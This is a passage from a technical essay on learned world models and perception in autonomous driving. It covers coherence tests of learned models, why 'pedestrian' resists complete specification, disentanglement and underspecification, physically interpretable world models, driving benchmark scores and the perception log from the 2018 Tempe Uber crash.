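| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues rebuilt a street map from the random-walk network's routes. The map contained flyovers that do not exist and streets with impossible orientations. They got a much better map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

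The incoherence affected performance once the networks had to leave their planned routes. The researchers replaced some turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. The shortest-route network produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time with no replacements, 66 per cent when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of replacement, and 6 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. The random-walk network, which was trained on more varied routes, produced valid routes 51 per cent of the time even when the chance was 75 per cent.

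These results are compatible with the theorem, which applies only to agents that remain competent across many goals. They also show that a network can store part of the state without having a coherent model. The probe could usually read the taxi's location from the activations, but the network's behaviour did not fit any possible map of Manhattan.

### Applying old knowledge to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could apply what it had learned to a different task. They trained the network on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions accurately, then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, those examples should have been enough to predict the other forces. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample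 of data.

The inductive bias probe is a general test that uses many small artificial tasks. In the simplest version, researchers randomly assign 0 or 1 to each true state, train the network on a few examples and examine its answers to new inputs. Inputs that share a state should get the same answer, and inputs from different states should usually get different answers across the tasks. In the board game Othello, the networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves instead of by the board itself. A driving network might similarly group scenes by the steering they require and lose distinctions that matter only later.

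*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit result to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only partly. The best linear readout of position had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their networks then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. They report that a network restricted to the most recent positions developed representations of Newtonian forces. This suggests that designers can influence a learned model through the input format and the length of memory, even without naming its variables.

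### What the term can mean for a robot

None of these coherence tests involved a robot, so applying them to driving is an inference. For a policy that only drives, the safest definition of "internal world model" is the activations that carry information about the surroundings and affect the car's actions. These activations may track the vehicle ahead accurately without forming a coherent representation of how traffic behaves. Engineers would therefore have to specify and test individual quantities, such as the distance to that vehicle, instead of assuming that success on one implies success on the rest. They could adapt the compression test by bringing the car to the same junction by different routes, with the same traffic and destination, and checking that it acts the same way.

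A robot that reliably achieved long chains of varied goals would probably have more of a world model. The theorem gives some reason to expect its behaviour to reflect accurate probabilities for common events, such as a grasp succeeding. Engineers would still have to find out whether the robot stores those probabilities in a form they can read. This is easier with Dreamer and V-JEPA 2, where the learned predictor is a separate part.

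## Why "pedestrian" has no complete written specification

The distance to the vehicle ahead is a length in metres, so designers can state what the number stands for and how far off it may be. The judgement that something ahead is a pedestrian is much harder to specify in this way. A car needs that judgement too, because a person at the kerb, unlike a bollard, may step into the road.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, treat this as a basic obstacle to showing that learned perception is safe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

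1. Verifying a detector means showing that it meets a specification.
2. The things it must recognise, such as pedestrians, have no definition in terms of pixels.
3. Training examples are a sample of pedestrians and do not define one.
4. Therefore nobody can verify a learned detector against a complete specification.

### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise follows from the meaning of "verify", but it leaves open how complete the specification has to be. Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input. A complete specification for a pedestrian detector would give the correct answer, yes or no, for every array of pixels the camera could produce.

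*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) defines a pedestrian as "a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider". A program cannot apply this to an image until someone defines "person", "road" and "rider" in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki also try defining a pedestrian by its parts, as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up. They can write this in formal logic, with symbols such as Leg and Torso, but a leg is no easier to define in pixels than a pedestrian. They call this the grounding problem. Each symbol gets its meaning from other symbols, and none of them connects to the sensor data.

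Formal notation does not supply a complete definition of "pedestrian". *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a specification language with a term pedestrian(x), which is true if x is a pedestrian according to ground truth. An engineer can use the term in a proof, but someone still has to look at x and decide whether it is a pedestrian.

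An image also does not fully determine the scene, and better definitions would not change that. From far enough away, a life-size photograph of a person can produce the same pixels as the person. The photograph is not a pedestrian, so no rule that uses only those pixels can classify both correctly. Video or lidar would usually distinguish the two, though each has ambiguities of its own.

Training examples do not completely specify "pedestrian", because many different rules agree on all the examples and disagree on other images. Even a 30-by-32-point image, the size ALVINN used, has about 10^2312 possible versions if each point can take 256 shades. Most are meaningless noise, but the realistic ones still far outnumber any training set. Salay and Czarnecki add that dangerous situations tend to be rare, so a set that represents ordinary driving well may contain very few of them.

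The conclusion seems right but narrow. A detector may be very good without a complete specification, and engineers may still verify it against a specification of part of its task.

### Four hard cases

Salay and Czarnecki also offer the rule that a pedestrian is less than eight feet (2.4 metres) tall. The table applies their two rules and the English definition to four awkward cases.

| What the camera records | Two legs, two arms, torso and head | Under eight feet | Person in the road, not riding |
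|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in a bulky mascot costume | May fail | May fail | Yes |
| A pedestrian's reflection in a shop window | Passes | Passes | No, the person is elsewhere |
| A person on a poster | Passes | Usually passes | No |
| Someone pushing a bicycle | Passes if both legs are visible | Passes | Yes |

Readers can apply the English definition sensibly in every case, but only because they already know what a person is. The body-part and height rules are closer to something a program could compute, but they misclassify the costume, the reflection and the poster.

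A specification could include rules about context. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a pedestrian cannot be inside a shop window, since a figure there may be a mannequin. This rule would also exclude reflections in the window, although a reflection can be the first sign of a real person coming round a corner. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for programs that track people in video, deals with posters by convention. Its labelling rules class "representations" of people as distractors, which are not targets for the tracker.

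Bicycles raise a different problem, because people can agree on what an image shows and still disagree about the label. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz et al., 2024) describes the usual rule for labelling street images, under which anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian and anyone else on a bicycle is a rider. A cyclist waiting at a red light with a foot down is therefore a pedestrian, and becomes a rider on setting off. The image often does not show whether the foot is touching the ground. MOTChallenge avoids the question by counting both cyclists and walkers as targets.

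### Rules for size, speed and continuity

The most direct way to deal with an incomplete specification is to specify what can be specified. A partial specification, such as the height rule, constrains every input and output, including those that no test set contains. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using such rules to check labels, guide training, test the finished network and catch errors on the road.

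Some of the most useful rules concern how an object changes over time. A sprinter at 12 metres a second covers about half a metre between frames at 25 frames a second, so a pedestrian who jumps three metres from one frame to the next must be an error. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed a language for rules of this kind, based on temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. One of their requirements is that a newly detected object must get a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. In a simpler notation than theirs, the part about keeping the class is

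G ∀i ∀c [ (class(i) = c ∧ X present(i)) → X (class(i) = c) ]

G means "at every frame" and X means "in the next frame". The formula means that at every frame, for every object i and class c, if i has class c and is still present in the next frame, then i has class c in that frame too.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues give an example from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, in which the SqueezeDet network labelled someone a cyclist for two frames and a pedestrian in the third. They also connect the rule to the Tempe crash, where the sensors detected the woman but the software did not settle on one class for her, so it could not predict her path. If the rule is too strict, an engineer can relax it to require the right class in four frames out of five.

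A computer can check the strict rule on any recording without ground truth, because the rule refers only to the program's own outputs. The rule therefore avoids the grounding problem, but it cannot show that those outputs are correct. A detector that labels a pedestrian a tree throughout the recording satisfies it, as does a detector that never reports anything. The rule also depends on the tracking software following each object correctly, so a program that starts a new track whenever it changes an object's class would pass.

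### Requiring what people can do

Another kind of partial rule requires the detector's answer to stay the same under certain changes to the image. If F is the detector and g is a change such as adding frost, the rule requires F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I. It is hard to decide how much frost the rule should cover, because enough frost will hide anything in the image.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit by experiment, on the principle that a change to an image that does not impair people should not impair the network. To measure how much an image had changed, the researchers used an existing formula for the share of visual information that survives a change and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means that nothing recognisable is left. They could not use the setting on a brightness control as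 the measure, because brightening helps a dark photograph but hurts a pale one.

Hu and colleagues then altered photographs, some with cars and some without, by random amounts. About 2,000 people took part online. Each saw an image for a fifth of a second and answered whether it showed a car, and five people judged each image. The researchers sorted the altered images by amount of change, smoothed the results, and used a statistical test to find the point at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. For frost, that point was 0.84. The requirement is therefore that a network be at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as on the same kind of images without frost. A companion requirement, with a frost threshold of 0.91, is only that the network's answers stay the same, so it can be checked without ground truth.

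None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but a network can miss that standard without clearly violating a requirement. For example, adding random noise reduced the accuracy of the network ResNet50 by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61, which is also compatible with no fall. The shortfalls were larger on a set of smaller, blurrier images, where one standard network's accuracy fell from 99.6 per cent to 95.7 per cent under frost.

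The same group ran a larger study with 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of image change. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that no network matched people over the full range from a clean image to an unrecognisable one, although a few were slightly better at particular levels of change. The study tested networks available by early 2024, so newer ones may do better.

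This approach gives designers a clearly justified number where they had none. But it specifies how stable the detector must be and does little to define a pedestrian. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, a network that correctly classifies a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones satisfies the accuracy requirement. The threshold also applies only to one task and one type of image. For frost, it was 0.84 on the sharper photographs and 0.61 on the blurrier ones. Both figures are for recognising cars, so a pedestrian detector would need a new experiment.

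The method covers only changes that a formula can produce. The group's earlier position paper, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues), showed why such changes matter. Noise too faint for people to notice made the detector YOLOv4 label an ordinary sign as a traffic light. But the paper leaves a change in a pedestrian's clothes as an open question, because nobody can write it as a transformation of the image. The method therefore still leaves the person in the mascot costume unspecified.

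### Specifying the car's behaviour

An engineer could also leave "pedestrian" undefined and specify what the car must do. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks "How do you specify 'a car'?" and recommends starting with the whole system. His example is automatic emergency braking, for which the requirement is

G (dist(ego vehicle, object) > Δ)

This requirement is that the distance between the car and the object is always greater than a safe minimum, Δ, and it does not mention the network's inputs or outputs. In simulations of such a system, Seshia and his co-workers found many images that the network misclassified. Some of the errors did not affect safety, but at least one was a real hazard. Under a requirement on the detector alone, all of them would have counted equally.

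Behaviour is also the only one of these targets that suits every end-to-end system. The rule about keeping a class can be checked only if the system produces a class, and a network that maps pixels directly to steering may not produce one.

A specification that says "object" instead of "pedestrian" can still depend on the concept of a pedestrian. In a simulator, the programmer placed every object and knows where it is. On the road, a car required to keep clear of everything would brake for a plastic bag, and a car required to keep clear of people has to tell which objects are people. Salay and Czarnecki make a similar point about obstacle detection, which engineers can program with lidar and radar. A car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians, but if it cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it has to know which is the person.

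A behavioural requirement also gives the team building the detector little guidance on how accurate it must be. One way to derive the required accuracy is to use a perception contract, which bounds the error at each true state tightly enough to prove the whole system safe.

### The dataset as the specification

In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry accepts that no usable specification picks out all and only the images that contain a stop sign. He proposes that a learned system's specification consist of the measures used to judge the system, their acceptable values, the context that justifies those values, and the training data.

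To show why context belongs on the list, Berry describes a program that searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain stop signs. It returns 400 images, and 190 of them are correct. The program has found 95 per cent of the signs, but fewer than half of its results are right. That is acceptable for collecting training images, since a person can discard the mistakes and has only 400 images to check instead of 1,000. In a moving car nobody can check the results, and the same program would make the car brake for signs that are not there. For the car, Berry suggests requiring the program to do at least as well as people on both measures. He guesses that people score about 99 per cent, and says someone should test this.

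If the data are the specification, the labelling guide is the closest thing to a written version of it. The guide is more general than the examples because it applies to any image, including those nobody has taken yet. It avoids the grounding problem by relying on readers who can already recognise a leg. However, Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite guide can cover every case, and that a longer guide causes new errors because labellers cannot remember all the rules.

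Their paper also scores how far labellers disagree. Suppose ten people say whether an image shows a human being. If eight say yes and two say no, the ambiguity is 1 − 2 × |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.4. A tie gives 1, and "can't tell" answers push the score towards 1. Schwirten and colleagues used a model to estimate how people would have answered, then removed images scoring 0.65 or more from the training set of a pedestrian detector. The new detector raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more pedestrians, especially partly hidden ones, which labellers find hard to agree on but a driver needs to know about. Deleting unclear examples therefore changes the specification without anyone editing a rule.

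Labelling rules may also suit a purpose other than driving. MOTChallenge counts people who are sitting or lying down as distractors. That may be reasonable for measuring how well a program follows people through a crowd, but a car has to recognise someone lying in the road.

Salay and Czarnecki reject a training set as a substitute for a specification because it covers only the cases it contains. They ask for the strongest partial specification that engineers can write and a separate data specification that requires more examples of high-risk situations. This seems better because someone can then find that the data lack, for instance, people in wheelchairs, which would be impossible if the data defined what was correct.

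### What perception engineers report

For *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues asked 19 practitioners from five companies how they handle this. They held seven interviews between December 2021 and April 2022, with people whose jobs ranged from machine-learning engineer to safety engineer. The researchers transcribed the interviews, tagged passages by topic and grouped the tags into themes.

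Participants had trouble writing requirements before development began. One said it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements" by the classical method of breaking a goal into smaller and smaller parts. This participant's team expected to start with a rough set of requirements and learn the rest from tests on real roads. Another participant questioned whether recognising 99 per cent of the labelled boxes was enough. Several teams worked from scenarios and the operational design domain instead of a full list of requirements.

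The hardest step was turning requirements for the car's behaviour into requirements for the labels. One participant could roughly estimate how accurate perception had to be, but could not work out from this how precisely labellers had to draw the boxes, because that depended on how the software would use them. Another described labellers who had to mark whether each vehicle was in the car's own lane, but did not know which lane that was during a lane change. A third said clients sometimes sent exact accuracy requirements with data that made them impossible to meet.

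These accounts fit the argument well, but they come from a small group recruited largely through the Swedish car industry. The team published three papers from the same interviews, so agreement among the papers is not independent confirmation.

### Whether hand-written detectors escaped the problem

A hand-written pedestrian detector has the same gap. Suppose its rule is that any upright shape between 0.3 and 1 metre wide that moves slower than 3 metres a second is a pedestrian. The code defines exactly what the program will do, but the rule can still be wrong. It can miss a wheelchair user or a runner and mistake a post for a pedestrian. The *Deformable Part Model*, an older method that represents a body as connected parts, comes closer to a readable specification, but according to Salay and Czarnecki, even this model was partly learned from examples.

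Older robots mostly avoided the problem by representing simpler things, such as whether something solid fills part of a grid cell, which people can check by physical measurement. The specification is missing because the robot has to recognise a human category, a task that learning made practical.

People cannot read a learned rule as they can read a programmer's code. Anyone who reads the code can object that it overlooks runners, even without a full definition of a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much this loss matters by scoring the methods that the main safety standard for car software recommends, giving more weight to those it recommends strongly.

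| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable program | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable program | 26% | 97% |

On these figures, a missing specification rules out about half of the testing methods and about half of the verification methods. An unreadable program hardly affects testing, but it rules out about three-quarters of the verification methods, including line-by-line code inspection. A learned pedestrian detector usually has both problems.

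## How far training can fix what a representation means

Designers who cannot write a complete definition of a pedestrian can still try to train a network so that one of its internal numbers represents a pedestrian. Training on driving alone does not ensure this, because it adjusts the network until the output is right, and many internal representations produce the same output.

Suppose one part of a driving network passes two numbers to the next part, the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed. If the next part starts by computing weighted sums of its inputs, training could just as well produce a network that passes the sum and difference of the two numbers, with weights that undo the mixing. Both networks drive identically in every situation, so no driving test can distinguish them. An engineer who assumes the first number is a distance will be right about only the first network.

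### Two factors that the data cannot separate

A network that also learns to compress and rebuild images will not necessarily find the meaningful quantities by itself. Researchers call a representation disentangled if a change in one real factor, such as distance, changes only one of its numbers. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning from unlabelled data cannot guarantee this without assumptions about both the network and the data.

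The simplest case has two factors. Let z₁ be the distance to the car ahead and z₂ its sideways position, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that they are independent and follow bell curves. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and v = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

u and v each have variance (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. Because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so they have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. A program that receives u and v can also recover the original factors, since z₁ = (u + v) / √2 and z₂ = (u − v) / √2, and draw the same images from them. The images therefore contain no evidence about which pair is the real one. But if the car ahead moves one unit further away, u and v both rise by 0.71, and if it drifts one unit sideways, both change again.

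The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density, including evenly spread ones, and there are infinitely many ways to mix the factors. Locatello and colleagues point out that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen design can exploit. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings each, 50 random seeds (which fix the random choices made in training) and seven sets of simple images. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores, method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the seed. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

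The theorem still holds, but the experiments used small images and methods from 2018. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree. The 2018 paper recommended research on weak supervision and on the order of events, and some later work on robot world models has used both.

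### Equal scores, different rules

A network can also learn the wrong rule and still do well on its test. Imagine a very simple one that brakes with strength

a × (brake lights ahead) + b × (gap closing)

where each cue is 0 or 1. If the two cues always occur together in the recordings, and the human driver then brakes with strength 1, any weights with a + b = 1 fit perfectly. One training run might end with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and another with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. Behind a car with broken brake lights, the first network brakes with strength 0.1 and the second with strength 0.8.

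D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they trained networks repeatedly with the same data and design, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks scored about equally on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which examine behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Some stress tests compare subgroups of the data, some use data that differ from the training set in a chosen way, and others change one feature of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. For the braking network, a test of the last kind would edit out the brake lights.

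D'Amour and colleagues found that the networks differed in how they failed. If the data simply favoured the wrong rule, all the networks should fail in much the same way, so training may be able to find the right rule but return another. Their study didn't include robots, but the argument doesn't depend on the application.

In imitation learning, where a network learns to copy a human driver, the data often favour the wrong rule. In one form of this problem, called causal confusion, the network learns to respond to something that accompanies the driver's action without causing it. Suppose a recording, at ten frames a second, shows a driver waiting 30 seconds at a red light and setting off on the last frame. A network that receives the car's speed can learn to stay still whenever the car is still. This rule gives the right action on 299 of the 300 frames without using the traffic light, but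 on the road the car would never set off. Elluswamy's network that brakes for shaking branches would be another example of causal confusion.

More recordings of the same kind would not help much, because the false cue would still predict the driver's actions. Designers can instead add situations in which that cue fails. ChauffeurNet, a driving system that Guan and colleagues describe, learned from artificially disturbed driving as well as ordinary recordings, so its training included recoveries from mistakes.

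### Labels, occupancy and bottlenecks

The most direct way to give an internal number a meaning is to train it against labels. If the label is the distance z₁, a network that outputs u has a mean squared error of 2 − √2, or about 0.59, even though u contains part of the distance, while a network that outputs z₁ has an error of zero. The labels therefore distinguish two outputs that the images alone could not, but only in the conditions that the labelled data cover, and they do not constrain the network's other internal numbers.

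Occupancy prediction applies the same idea to space. For each cell around the car, the network must predict whether something fills it now or will soon. Designers can take many of the training labels from lidar without having to define a pedestrian. Each output again has the physical meaning of a cell in a hand-written grid, but like that cell, it does not distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block.

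An auxiliary loss, which is an extra term in the error that training minimises, gives a variable a meaning only if the target it is trained to match has one. *Token Is All You Need* (Sang, 2025) compressed an overhead map of the road and nearby vehicles into 16 learned vectors and used them to plan three seconds of driving. One version added a loss that pulled the predicted next vectors towards those the network later computed from the real scene. This loss makes the predictions consistent with the later vectors but doesn't make them readable, because rotating every vector in the same way leaves the distances between them, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

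Sang's results also show that an auxiliary loss can help or hurt. When the planner used the predicted vectors, the loss raised the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.382 to 0.492 metres. When it used only the current vectors, the loss reduced that distance from 0.487 to 0.459 metres. Sang concludes that explicit reconstruction degrades performance, which fits only the first comparison. The evidence is weak because the tests replayed recordings and gave the network clean perception data.

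A concept bottleneck is stricter because the network must first predict a list of named quantities, and the action may depend only on those. DeepDriving, an early system that Guan and colleagues mention, was close to this design. It predicted affordances (quantities relevant to driving, such as the distance to the car ahead) rather than the controls directly. A bottleneck prevents the planner from bypassing the readable outputs but, like an object list, it discards cues such as the hen's raised foot.

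A concept's value can still carry information beyond its intended meaning. Suppose a network is trained as a whole and its only concept is the probability that a pedestrian is ahead. It could output 0.98 for a pedestrian who faces the road and 0.99 for one who faces away. With the usual error measure, −ln p, the first answer adds an error of 0.020 and the second 0.010. If both errors are weighted equally, training will favour this encoding when knowing which way the pedestrian faces reduces the planning error by more than the difference of 0.01. The planner would then respond to the difference between 0.98 and 0.99, although an engineer would see both outputs as confident, correct detections.

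Designers can block this code by rounding each probability to 0 or 1, but rounding discards information about how uncertain each detection is. They can also train the concept predictor first, freeze it and then train the planner. Training the planner then can't make the predictor encode extra information, although the planner may still learn to use accidental patterns in the probabilities.

### Weak labels and known physics

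Exact labels for every quantity are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper constraints. In *Trajectory Prediction with Linguistic Representations*, Kuo, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to describe road users' movements in words and use the descriptions to predict their paths. Only some of the training examples had captions, and the model learned what each word meant without labels for individual words. The approach improved accuracy on Argoverse, a public driving dataset. Designers can read the words, but training still determines exactly when each one applies.

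Physics offers another constraint. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, give a definition that covers both the state and how it changes. There must be a mapping ν that turns the latent state z into physical variables, and it must satisfy

ν(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(ν(z))

Here dyn is the network's prediction step and dyn_phys is the true one. Suppose z decodes to a car 20 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 5 metres a second. The network's prediction for one second later should then decode to 15 metres, the same result as decoding z first and then applying the physics. Peper and colleagues rated 48 published world models for the interpretability of their states and dynamics, and none received the top rating for both. OccWorld, which predicts occupancy, got "strong" for its state and no rating for its dynamics.

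They then tested four design principles on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Each network had 64 latent numbers, and in the baseline the first few already had physical labels. Separating the part of the encoder that handles images from the part that estimates the state reduced errors over longer predictions. Calculating velocities from labelled positions and using them as extra labels also reduced these errors. A third change, requiring the latent position to shift whenever the lander shifted in the image, helped more with the lander than with the cart.

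The fourth principle was to draw the predicted image in three pieces, with a small network for each, so that the networks would be easier to verify, but this had a clear drawback.

| Task | Image generator | Parameters | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Single | 200,259 | 0.029 |
| Cart and pole | Three parts | 144,665 | 0.052 |
| Lander | Single | 360,773 | 0.188 |
| Lander | Three parts | 78,101 | 0.306 |

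The error rose by 81 per cent in one task and 63 per cent in the other, though Peper and colleagues call the quality comparable. The three-part generators also received the exact physical state while the single generators received latent numbers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the image.

In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), from the same laboratory, tested whether rough labels are enough. They replaced each true value with an interval up to 10 per cent as wide as the variable's range. On a 100-metre track, a 5 per cent interval is 5 metres wide, and its centre can be up to 2.5 metres from the true value. They drew 50 values from each interval and trained the network to output the average.

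They also supplied the equations of motion. For a small simulated racing car, the new heading is the old heading plus

(speed / L) × tan(steering angle) × time step

and training had to find only L, the distance between the axles. In principle, such equations could help fix the meaning of the latent variables, since a mixture of position and heading would not obey them. But Mao and colleagues froze the encoder before they fitted the equations, so in their design the labels gave the variables their meaning and the equations governed how those variables changed.

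The models with built-in physics were trained on 60,000 runs for each of three simulated tasks, the pole, the lander and the racing car. They predicted 30 steps ahead more accurately than networks without built-in physics, and recovered physical constants such as the mass of the pole with small errors. The constants for the racing car could not be checked because their true values were unknown.

Mao and colleagues fed the models' reconstructed images to existing controllers to test whether the images kept the details needed for control. The table gives the percentage of correct actions for the lander. In the two-stage designs, one network compresses the image and a second extracts the physical state. The discrete designs restrict each compressed image to entries from a fixed set of 512 vectors.

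| Design | Exact labels | 5% intervals | 10% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, continuous | 93.0 | 90.5 | 87.1 |
| One stage, discrete | 85.5 | 82.1 | 78.3 |
| Two stages, continuous | 86.2 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| Two stages, discrete | 91.5 | 88.6 | 84.5 |

Mao and colleagues prefer the two-stage discrete design, mainly because it predicted best. They describe the drop in controller performance as minimal, although the table shows a drop of 5.9 to 7.2 points when the widest intervals replace exact labels.

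The weak labels were also easier to learn from than many real ones. The researchers made them by adding random shifts to the simulator's true values. Forward and backward shifts were equally likely, so the errors tended to cancel over the training set. A satellite positioning receiver may err in the same direction every time it passes the same tall buildings, and a network trained on its readings would learn to reproduce that error. The study did not test unfamiliar conditions, and the researchers expect predictions to get worse when the equations leave out something important, such as tyre slip.

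### Driving scores without perception

Even a correctly labelled output may have little effect on the action, as with UniAD's decoded boxes. Engineers can test for this by removing or corrupting one output and measuring the change in the plan. Removing perception altogether shows how much of a driving score a system can get without it.

NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, includes a small network that receives only the car's own motion and a route command, with no camera images. *Driving on Registers*, by Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, lists the network's scores beside those of other systems, all out of 100.

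| System | Information or training | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-motion network | No images | 93.0 | 77.3 | 65.6 |
| UniAD | Labelled intermediate outputs | 97.8 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| World4Drive | No perception labels | 97.4 | 94.3 | 85.1 |
| PDM-Closed | True state of the surroundings | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.1 |
| DrivoR | No 3D labels | 99.0 | 98.9 | 93.7 |
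| Human driver | | 100 | 100 | 94.8 |

The network without images earned 69 per cent of the human driver's overall score, and its collision score was only 4.8 points below UniAD's. A collision score of 93 is therefore poor evidence that a system represents other vehicles. The score for staying on the road separates the systems better, presumably because a car cannot follow a bend it does not perceive. Older benchmarks that measure only the distance from the human driver's path have a similar weakness, and Guan and colleagues warn that these measures are limited evidence of safe driving.

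The table also suggests that labelled intermediate outputs are not necessary for a high score. DrivoR, the system that Kirby and colleagues built, compresses four camera images into 64 vectors with no assigned meaning and scores 10.3 points more than UniAD. That gap does not measure how much readable outputs lower a score, because the systems differ in many other ways. DrivoR adapts a small pretrained image network and learns to predict the component scores that the benchmark uses to judge it. Computing those scores for training requires the true positions of other vehicles, so labels shape DrivoR indirectly. An accurate world model is not enough for a high score either, since PDM-Closed had the true state and still scored less than DrivoR.

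Training the same system with and without the labels would give a fairer estimate of how much they reduce performance. Work on underspecification by D'Amour and colleagues gives some reason to expect a small reduction where the right rule is among many that fit the data equally well. They suggest that enforcing the right structure need not reduce ordinary test performance.

The ranking is less clear in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator. DrivoR scored 35.7 on average and UniAD 32.7. UniAD did better on medium scenarios (45.8 against 34.6) and slightly better on hard ones, but DrivoR did much better on extreme ones (32.5 against 6.6).

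DrivoR has readable outputs that affect its driving. It proposes several paths, predicts separate scores for qualities such as safety, comfort and progress, and follows the path with the best combined score. If engineers give more weight to safety, the car may choose a different path. Kirby and colleagues prevent one kind of leak by giving the scoring part each finished path but not the internal vectors that produced it. However, the scores describe the proposed paths, not the surroundings. A low safety score can show that DrivoR predicts a bad outcome for a path without showing which object it predicts the car will hit, or whether it has represented that object at all.

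## Auditing a trained model from the inside

Engineers can audit an explicit representation by reading a log, but to audit a latent one they have to infer from the network's activations what the robot represented. Two crash investigations show how much engineers can learn from a readable log, and an audit of a latent representation would have to match that.

### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data, which included how the software classified Herzberg at each point, each path it predicted for her, and the actions it planned and carried out. Investigators played back the sensor data to build a timeline. The final row below comes from a report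 on the investigation by KPBS (2019), a San Diego broadcaster.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
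| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's usual goal was to continue along its lane, while an object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have moved about 4.2 metres, roughly the width of a lane, between the first detection and the switch to "bicycle". A program that kept her positions could have calculated that she was crossing, even with the wrong class.

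The design also gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. KPBS quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the full report, however, the software could predict a crossing from a person's speed if it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

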